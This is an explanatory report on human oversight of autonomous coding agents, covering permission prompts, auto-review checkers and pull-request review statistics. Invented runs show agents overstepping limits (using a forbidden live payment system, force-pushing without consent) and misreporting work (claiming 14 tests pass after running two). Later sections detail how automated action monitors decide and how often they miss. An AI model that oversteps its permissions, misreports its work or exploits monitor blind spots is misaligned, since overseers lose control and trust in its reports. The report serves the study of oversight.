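# Human oversight of autonomous coding agents: what a person can verify when the agent plans, tests and revises by itself

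## What does a coding agent do by itself, and where can a person check it?

A coding agent is a computer program that writes and changes other programs on request. It is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reads and produces text. Other software runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and choose its next step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. Human oversight of a coding agent is whatever a person does to keep the work within bounds and check whether it is right, from writing instructions to reading the finished code.

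Early AI coding tools, from about 2021, needed little separate oversight because they completed a line or a small block while a programmer typed, and the programmer read each suggestion before accepting it. In *Intent Formalization*, a Microsoft Research article, Lahiri (2026) describes the programmer's role as having since shifted from author to supervisor, and in some cases to passive consumer of the code. An agent can now take a request and return a finished change with no human decision in between.

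### The loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. In an agent, some of that text is a tool call, which requests one action, such as running a command or replacing certain lines in a file. The harness, the software around the model, carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model has received so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. Bolin (2026) explains this cycle for OpenAI's Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user.

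The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, or when the harness stops the run at a limit on rounds or spending. Neither condition establishes that the work is complete. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Agent loop* gives "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now" as an example of a final message without a tool call.

A coding agent plans and tests in the same loop. Codex gives the model a tool for writing and updating a plan. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together (gathering context, acting and verifying), with the model deciding what each step requires. So the agent chooses whether to test its work, which tests to run and when to stop revising, unless a person has given it instructions about these choices.

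### An invented task: partial refunds

In this invented example, an online shop's billing program has a function (a named piece of code that does one job) that refunds an order in full. A developer types a request: "Let support staff refund part of an order, and make sure that refunds on an order do not exceed what the customer paid." The developer means the total of all refunds on the order. This sentence is the whole specification, the statement of what the software is supposed to do.

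The run goes like this:

1. The agent searches the project and reads the billing function. It also reads the test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare each result with an expected answer. The suite has 12 tests, all written by people.
2. It writes a plan: let the function accept an amount, refuse any refund above what the customer paid, add tests, run everything.
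3. It edits the function. The new code compares the requested refund with the amount paid and refuses it if it is larger. The code takes no account of earlier refunds.
4. It runs the test suite. One old test fails, because it calls the function without giving an amount. The agent revises the code so that a missing amount means a full refund, and all 12 tests pass.
5. It writes two new tests. In one, a customer has paid $100 and staff try to refund $101; the expected answer is a refusal. In the other, a customer has paid $100 and staff refund $60 and later $50; the expected answer is that both go through, since each is below $100.
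6. It runs the suite again, and all 14 tests pass.
7. It ends with a message: staff can now refund part of an order, refunds cannot exceed the amount paid, and all 14 tests pass.

The shop will now refund $110 on a $100 order. This is a silent defect, a fault that none of the visible checks reveals.

The old test caught a mistake in step 4 because a person had set its expected answer earlier, independently of the agent's reading of the request. The tests in step 5 are self-tests, which the agent wrote and ran on its own work. Their expected answers came from the same reading of the rule as the code. Programmers knew about this problem long before language models. *Myers' testing principles* (2015), a set of lecture slides from the University of Auckland, quotes a textbook in which Glenford Myers writes that a programmer who has misunderstood the specification will probably carry the misunderstanding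 into the tests. Myers recommended that somebody else do the testing.

The message in step 7 is the agent's work report, its own account of what it did and what it established. Most users will read it first, and some will read only that.

### Where a person can look

Before the run, a person can shape the instructions and read the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent explores the project and proposes changes but, in most set-ups, cannot edit the source code until the user approves. In the refund case, approval would have changed nothing, because the planned step "refuse any refund above what the customer paid" is close to the developer's own wording, and the developer would have read it as they had meant it. A worked example in the plan, with a $60 refund followed by a $50 one, would have exposed the difference between the developer's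 reading and the agent's.

An agent can also lose instructions during a long run. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that this summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and recommends keeping lasting rules in a separate file.

While the agent works, the harness can pause before an action and request the user's approval. This permission prompt is one kind of checkpoint, which is any point where work waits for a person's decision. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. If the user refuses an action, the model receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and typically tries another way.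 The user can also watch the actions as they happen and interrupt at any moment. In the refund task, the developer would have seen prompts for editing the billing file and running the tests, and would have wanted both actions.

After the agent finishes, a person can examine more, including the diff, which is the line-by-line difference between the code before and after the change. The refund fault appears there as an omission, since no line adds up the earlier refunds. A reader would find it more easily in the new test, which refunds $60 and $50 on a $100 order and treats acceptance as the correct result. In a team, the diff usually arrives inside a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it joins the shared code. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the parts: a description with discussion, the history of the change, the results of automatic checks, and the diff. Here the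 automatic checks would show 14 passes. If the agent opens the pull request, it may also write the description, so a reviewer would start from the agent's account.

The fullest record of the run is the trace, which is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code saves it as a text file on the user's machine. From the trace, the developer could confirm that the agent ran all 14 tests and see how it dealt with the failure in step 4. The trace does not contain what the developer meant by "refunds on an order".

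These places roughly match the four forms of oversight work in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026): a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. Which forms a task needs depends partly on what a person can still undo. Claude Code copies each file before editing it and can restore the copy, but it cannot undo an action on a remote system such as a database. A wrong line in the billing function can wait for review if the review comes before the shop puts the code into use, but a person needs to check a refund to a real customer's bank account before the agent sends it.

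### Permitted, right and truthfully reported

A person who checks an agent's work may want to know whether each action was permitted, whether the delivered code is right, or whether the agent's account is true. People easily confuse these questions. A developer who has approved forty tool calls in a row, for example, may well feel that they have reviewed the work. Small changes to the invented run can change the answer to one question without changing the others.

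| Invented run | Actions permitted? | Code right? | Account true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent limits each refund separately and reports that refunds cannot exceed the amount paid | Yes | No | Partly: the tests do pass, but the limit does not hold |
| The agent adds up refunds correctly, but tries its code on the live payment system, which the developer had forbidden, and reports having done so | No | Yes | Yes |
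| The agent adds up refunds correctly, runs only its two new tests and reports that all 14 pass | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent limits each refund separately and reports that it did not count earlier refunds | Yes | No | Yes |

"Permitted" here means authorised by the user, which can be narrower than what the harness allows. For example, a developer may tell the agent never to use the live payment system while the harness settings still allow commands that use it. "True" means only that the agent's account matches what happened. An agent can give a false account by mistake, and a reader can find the mismatch without knowing what the agent intended.

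The agent's actions, its code and its account of the work each require different evidence. A person checks the actions by comparing the trace with the permissions, the code by comparing it with a statement of what it should do, and the account by comparing it with both the trace and the code. The last row of the table shows the failure that is easiest for a supervisor to spot, because an accurate report of wrong code lets the developer see the mistake in one sentence. In the original run, the sentence about the limit was false as the developer understood it but true in the sense the agent used, and no entry in the trace contradicts it.

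### What a passing test is evidence of

A test runs the code on one chosen case. Dijkstra (1970) concluded in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who tests the circuit without considering how it works inside can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases.

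The refund function also has too many possible inputs to test them all. For orders of up to $1,000, counted in cents, with two refunds each, the order and the two refunds can each have 100,000 values, which makes 10^15 combinations. Testing them at a million per second would take about 32 years, and a third refund would raise that to about three million years. A program with more parts is also less likely to be correct. If each of N parts is correct with probability p, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole program is correct at something like p^N. With 100 parts at 99 per cent each, that is about 37 per cent.

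In the invented run, the agent's second test covered a case where the code fails, but the test passed because its expected answer was wrong. The problem was not too small a sample, since a thousand more tests based on the same reading would also have passed. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and somebody has to check whether they capture the user's intent.

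Suppose instead that the shop's accountant had written a test with the same $60 and $50, expecting the code to refuse the second refund, and had kept it where the agent could not read it, to judge the work afterwards. This is called a hidden test, and the agent's code would fail it. Researchers use hidden tests to score agents because an agent cannot fit its code to a test it has not seen. But a hidden test also covers only a sample of cases, and the accountant could also have misread the rule.

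Lahiri notes that testing checks a program against its specification on finitely many inputs, while a proof checks it on all possible inputs. If the developer wrote in formal logic that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the amount paid, verification software could show that the agent's function breaks the rule. But satisfying this rule doesn't mean the function works, because a function that refuses every refund also satisfies it.

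Lahiri gives a real case of this kind. The language model GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. Such a specification is sound, because it rejects no correct program, but incomplete, because it accepts some incorrect ones. The fix was to also require every shared element to appear in the result.

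The refund rule needs a similar addition requiring that a refund within the remaining amount go through. Even then, it misses cases such as a refund of minus $20, which would charge the customer, or two staff members refunding the same order at the same moment. People also easily forget to rule out unwanted extra behavior. Myers's example was a payroll program that prints every paycheck correctly but also prints some for employees who do not exist.

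A complete specification can still be the wrong one. Lahiri's simplest example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One user would expect 1, 2, 3, 4, while another, who wants every repeated number gone, would expect 1, 3, 4. A programmer could prove a program correct for either reading, but the proof would not show which one the user meant. Lahiri argues that only the user can judge that. In the refund task, the developer could have settled the matter by saying whether a $50 refund should go through after a $60 refund on a $100 order, but the agent never asked.

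## How many human checkpoints have been removed?

The developer in the refund example could have refused a permission prompt, interrupted the run or read the diff afterwards. Since 2025, many developers have given up some of these checks by letting agents act without asking, and a small group lets agents run for much longer at a time. At one company with unusually good records, people now look at a smaller share of finished changes. Permission prompts have clearly become rarer, but the decline in review is harder to measure because researchers disagree about who counts as a reviewer.

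### Fewer stops during a run

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before most actions. The user could write an allow-rule, which lets Claude Code run a certain kind of command without asking, or switch to a bypass mode, which turns off nearly all the prompts. Rules that forbid an action still apply in bypass mode.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, which lets the agent run matching commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule might permit only the command that runs the tests. A common broad rule permits any command that starts Python, which allows nearly everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. Anthropic gives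 figures of 43% for broad rules like this and another 5% for rules that allow every shell command. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules. Almost all rule-writers would have broad rules under the first reading, and about half under the second.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who turned off all approval prompts with people who once silenced a single prompt. The most informative figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, because in those sessions the user had given up approval before the agent did anything.

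On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in. In auto mode, a reviewing model blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then usually tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness returns to manual approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, on the same plans.

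Anthropic justified the August change partly with an experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

The new default removed a human check for users who had been reading every prompt, but added an automated check for those who had been bypassing prompts and accepted the switch. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest allow-rules, so Python commands that used to run unexamined now go to the second model. Changes to individual settings files had already removed much of the human oversight that auto mode appears to replace.

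OpenAI's Codex started from a different arrangement. OpenAI's documentation describes a default in which the agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit project files and run local commands, and asks only when it needs to go beyond that area. In late April 2026 OpenAI released an optional mode called Auto-review, in which a separate agent answers those requests in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

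- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval in either mode.
- The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval.
- Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused 7.
- After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, which left three stops for a person.

OpenAI estimates that sessions generally stop for human approval about 200 times less often. But even with manual approval, nobody was asked about 93% of these actions. The number of prompts is a poor way to compare oversight between products because it depends heavily on which actions the harness requires approval for.

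Codex also has a Full Access mode, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command that begins with "python", much like Claude Code's users. They don't report how many sessions run with full access, and they give no figure for customers, so OpenAI has no published figure to compare with Anthropic's 25%. OpenAI has kept the user as the default reviewer. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends asking for approval for most tasks, and desktop app users must first enable the other modes in settings.

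### What experienced users do instead of approving

A user who turns off prompts may still be paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's habits change as they use Claude Code more. The company used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse interactive sessions, so Claude did much of the classifying and the researchers could not read the underlying conversations.

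Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions broke into 5% of turns, and more experienced users into about 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which experienced users monitor the work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This is plausible and probably true of some users, but less reassuring explanations fit the data about equally well.

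A user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt. With automatic approval, a user can object during a run only by interrupting it, so interruptions could rise even if users objected no more often than before. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run.

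An interruption doesn't usually mean that the user caught a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic's study doesn't measure how often something went wrong that experienced users should have stopped, so it can't establish that they monitor well. It also can't distinguish a user who watched a whole turn and found nothing to object to from one who wasn't watching.

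Anthropic found a related pattern among other companies' agents that use its models through its API. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people seem to be least involved in the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

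The agent initiates some of the remaining stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. These pauses are useful, but they only happen when the model detects that something is unclear. The refund agent didn't pause to ask about the rule because it had already settled on one reading.

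### Longer runs, and more of them at once

Most turns are still short, but the longest have grown. In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The growth was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. To Anthropic, this suggests that users were becoming more trusting and ambitious, in addition to the models becoming more capable. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. One possible reason is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. People may also have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is only a rough measure of independence, because a faster model finishes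 the same work sooner.

Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This would fit with people intervening less because the agent had become more reliable, although Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working with the company, reports newer figures for Codex. It adds up the time that each person's agents were active during a day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, roughly equal to three agents working around the clock. If that employee worked an eight-hour day, their agents ran for about nine hours for every hour in which the person could have watched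 them.

Part of this comes from running agents side by side. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, since its employees know the tools well and face no limits on use. Their totals also sum separate turns, so they don't measure how long any one agent went without a person. Still, the totals show that the heaviest users can no longer watch the work live and have to do any checking afterwards.

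### Who looks at the pull request

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) studied 25,264 pull requests made with GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Code in 2,361 popular public projects. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed and committed code. Another 9.8% had one reviewer and no human changes to the code, so one person handled 88.7% of the pull requests.

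The paper appeared in 2026, but the pull requests date from May to July 2025. The figure is also weaker evidence of review than it sounds, because all five of Raida and Hou's categories include at least one human reviewer, leaving no category for pull requests that nobody reviewed. Yet other researchers found that about half of the agent pull requests merged around that time had no human review. A likely explanation is that Raida and Hou also identified participants from merge and close events, so they may have counted people who did little more than merge or close the pull request. The 78.9% is good evidence that responsibility usually fell on one person, but it doesn't establish that the person read the code.

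*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on the trend, taken from the full pull request histories of a large set of public projects. In mid-2025, more than 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge an agent's work grew from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours. So on public projects, this checkpoint has partly come back.

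But the 12% counts a pull request as reviewed if the only person who looked at it was the one who had set the agent to work. Agarwal and colleagues also broke down who took part, averaging across projects for the whole period from May 2025:

| Humans who reviewed the merged pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
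| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether oversight has become stronger or weaker depends on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If the agent is the author, that person does count, and 65.5% of agent pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human ones. If the agent is a tool, that person was checking their own work, and the figure for agents falls to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. The person who made the request knows what they meant by it, which helps them judge the code, but they are badly placed to notice what they forgot to ask for, which a colleague might catch.

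The same study found that in projects that merge work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Developers probably regard tests as low-risk because customers never run them. In the refund example, however, the mistake was easiest to see in the new test.

Other counts from 2026 differ considerably. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and early June and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer, not counting the author. The sample is small, and the rate varied by agent. Humans reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests and 33.3% of Claude Code's. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report that 71% of the agent pull requests in their sample had a recorded review, but 57.6% of those were reviewed only by other AI agents, so about 30% of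 the total had a recorded human review.

People who run agents on a large scale may have their code reviewed least. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from organisations that develop AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically only 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently. For contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators, however, the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation does not explain all of the difference.

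All of these studies rely on review records, which can understate or overstate how much people checked. A maintainer may read a change carefully and leave no comment. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents acted through people's own accounts, so an approval under a person's name did not show that the person had looked.

### One company that doubled its output

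Public projects are a poor guide to what happens inside companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each of them merged, using AI tools on which the company set no spending limit.

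Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they adopted the tools, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools, and two alternative methods gave smaller and statistically weaker effects. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

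The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

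These percentages don't show that people at the company were reviewing more code than ever. Combined with the growth in volume, they imply that the number of pull requests with human review grew about 2.4-fold, and the number without it about ninefold. He and colleagues also found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get human review than other work by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI code for lighter treatment. There was too much code for people to review it all, and late in the period the company began sending some of it through AI review and automatic approval.

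Two measures in the study showed no sign that more bad code was getting through. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the one or two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers did not open bug fixes more often than new features.

A team reverts a change when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than repair it. A steady revert share is therefore reasonable evidence that the company was not shipping a lot of code that visibly broke things, but much weaker evidence about silent defects. Nobody would have had a reason to revert the refund code until somebody compared refunds with payments, and even then the developer would probably have added the missing sum in a new pull request. Less thorough review might even lower the number of reverts, if fewer people understand the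 code well enough to see its faults.

The share of pull requests that are reverts also depends on total output. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, and their share fell only because all pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. He and colleagues note that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or the cost of maintaining the code later, and they claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality.

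A company with unlimited AI budgets may be unusual, but people elsewhere describe similar pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey was conducted by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, and sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and has an obvious interest in that finding.

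In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote, while 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. Both can be true, since a pull request can have a human and an automated review. However, 82% looks high compared with the review records from He and colleagues' company. Respondents may also be using "review" loosely, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most organisations would struggle to tell whether lighter review was letting more defects through.

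## Does approving each action catch the dangerous ones?

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it argued that users who are asked to approve each action let most of the dangerous ones through. The evidence for this is fairly strong, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which also makes the automated check that now approves actions. It also concerns only whether an agent's actions are permitted, and every action in the original refund example was permitted.

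### What a prompt asks of the user

A permission prompt for a shell command usually shows the command and lets the user approve or refuse it. To decide well, the user has to work out what the command will do on their machine and whether that falls within what they asked for, and the text of the command often isn't enough to tell. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command for this job. A file in the project folder determines what "clean" deletes. In one folder it deletes only the build files, which the second half of the command recreates. In another it deletes the source code and the project's history. A user who reads the command carefully and knows what it normally does would probably approve it in both folders.

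This happens in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble that agents had caused with users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without showing its effect on the files. (A few reports involved both.)

Prompts for other kinds of action can be more informative. For example, a request to edit a file can include the diff. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), diffs and plans give users the most information, but most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

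Reading every prompt also takes time and rarely changes the developer's decision. Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. They would see a dangerous one about every ten working days, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones. Security researchers have long observed that people stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation.

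Some developers also say they approve requests without reading them carefully. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permission prompts. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. One interviewee said prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

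About three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to focus attention, but it only works if the user can recognise such a request from the prompt. Someone skimming for deletions could easily miss `make clean`, which typically deletes build files.

### What the approval rates show

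Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took this as a sign that many users approve them by reflex, though it acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention. If 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve the other 99%. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% doesn't show that users became less careful either, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted approvals or whether the two figures cover similar users and commands.

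Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic concludes that people scrutinise plans more. This is probably right, since a plan is written in ordinary language and appears once per task. However, rejecting a plan is also the normal way to request changes to it. The menu option reads "No, keep planning", and a user may choose it because they would prefer a different design. Many of the rejections were probably disagreements about how to do the work, so the 39% figure doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

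### One dangerous prompt per session

To measure attention directly, researchers need to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

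The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. By subtraction, the testers and the check both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the other 110.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
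| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The check alone lets 116 dangerous commands through, and requiring a tester's approval as well reduces that to 110. The testers would therefore have stopped about one in twenty of the commands that the check missed, and they would have had to keep answering every prompt to do so. Adding the check to the testers' approval makes far more difference, cutting the misses from 910 to 110.

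Human approval adds less to the check than the testers' 13.6% catch rate suggests. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some looked less dangerous than others.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Those who had got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared may have clicked faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show it.

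Fatigue during the session can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because even early on about five in six dangerous commands got through. The testers may already have been in the habit of clicking through approvals in their ordinary work. They may also not have understood the commands, or not have cared much what happened in a test environment.

A smaller experiment suggests that people do better when they understand the request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports on 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, with prompts that described each action in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who were asked to approve each action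 individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions.

That is over four times the testers' rate, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to wording alone. Yan's participants saw few prompts, and some of the overreach was harmless. Almost nine in ten approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only about one in five let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling.

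Yan also tested whether people pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. In a second group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. These participants approved 46% of the overreach, against 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The small difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing harmless prompts made people stricter about the rest.

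### How the automated check decides

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, plus commands that match the user's own narrow allow-rules. These run immediately. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without a check, except for edits to certain protected files, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control, the system that records each change to the code. The third covers nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Only these actions go to the checking model, so it doesn't review most of the code the agent writes.

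The checking model works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model evaluates the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

Anthropic's March article reports the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a check blocks. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the two stages together. In a session with 200 harmless calls, the first stage alone would mistakenly block about 17, and the two together would block fewer than one.

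The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted while trying to help. The false negative rate, or the share of dangerous actions allowed, was 6.6% for the first stage and 17% for the full check, which is about nine of the 52. Anthropic accepted the higher rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

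The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. The full check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because an agent can produce a convincing argument for a bad action. It might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier, or that the files certainly belonged to the agent. Without that text, the checking model has to compare the action with what the user wrote. The harness also removes the results of tool calls, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

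Anthropic also tried giving the check the agent's messages and the tool results, which made it worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent found the job's name by searching or made it up. Anthropic's current documentation says that the check also receives the contents of the file where users keep standing instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives information on whether any exists.

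### The commonest mistake is about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code and can destroy other people's work. The request was related to the action but did not authorise it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the check treated this as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

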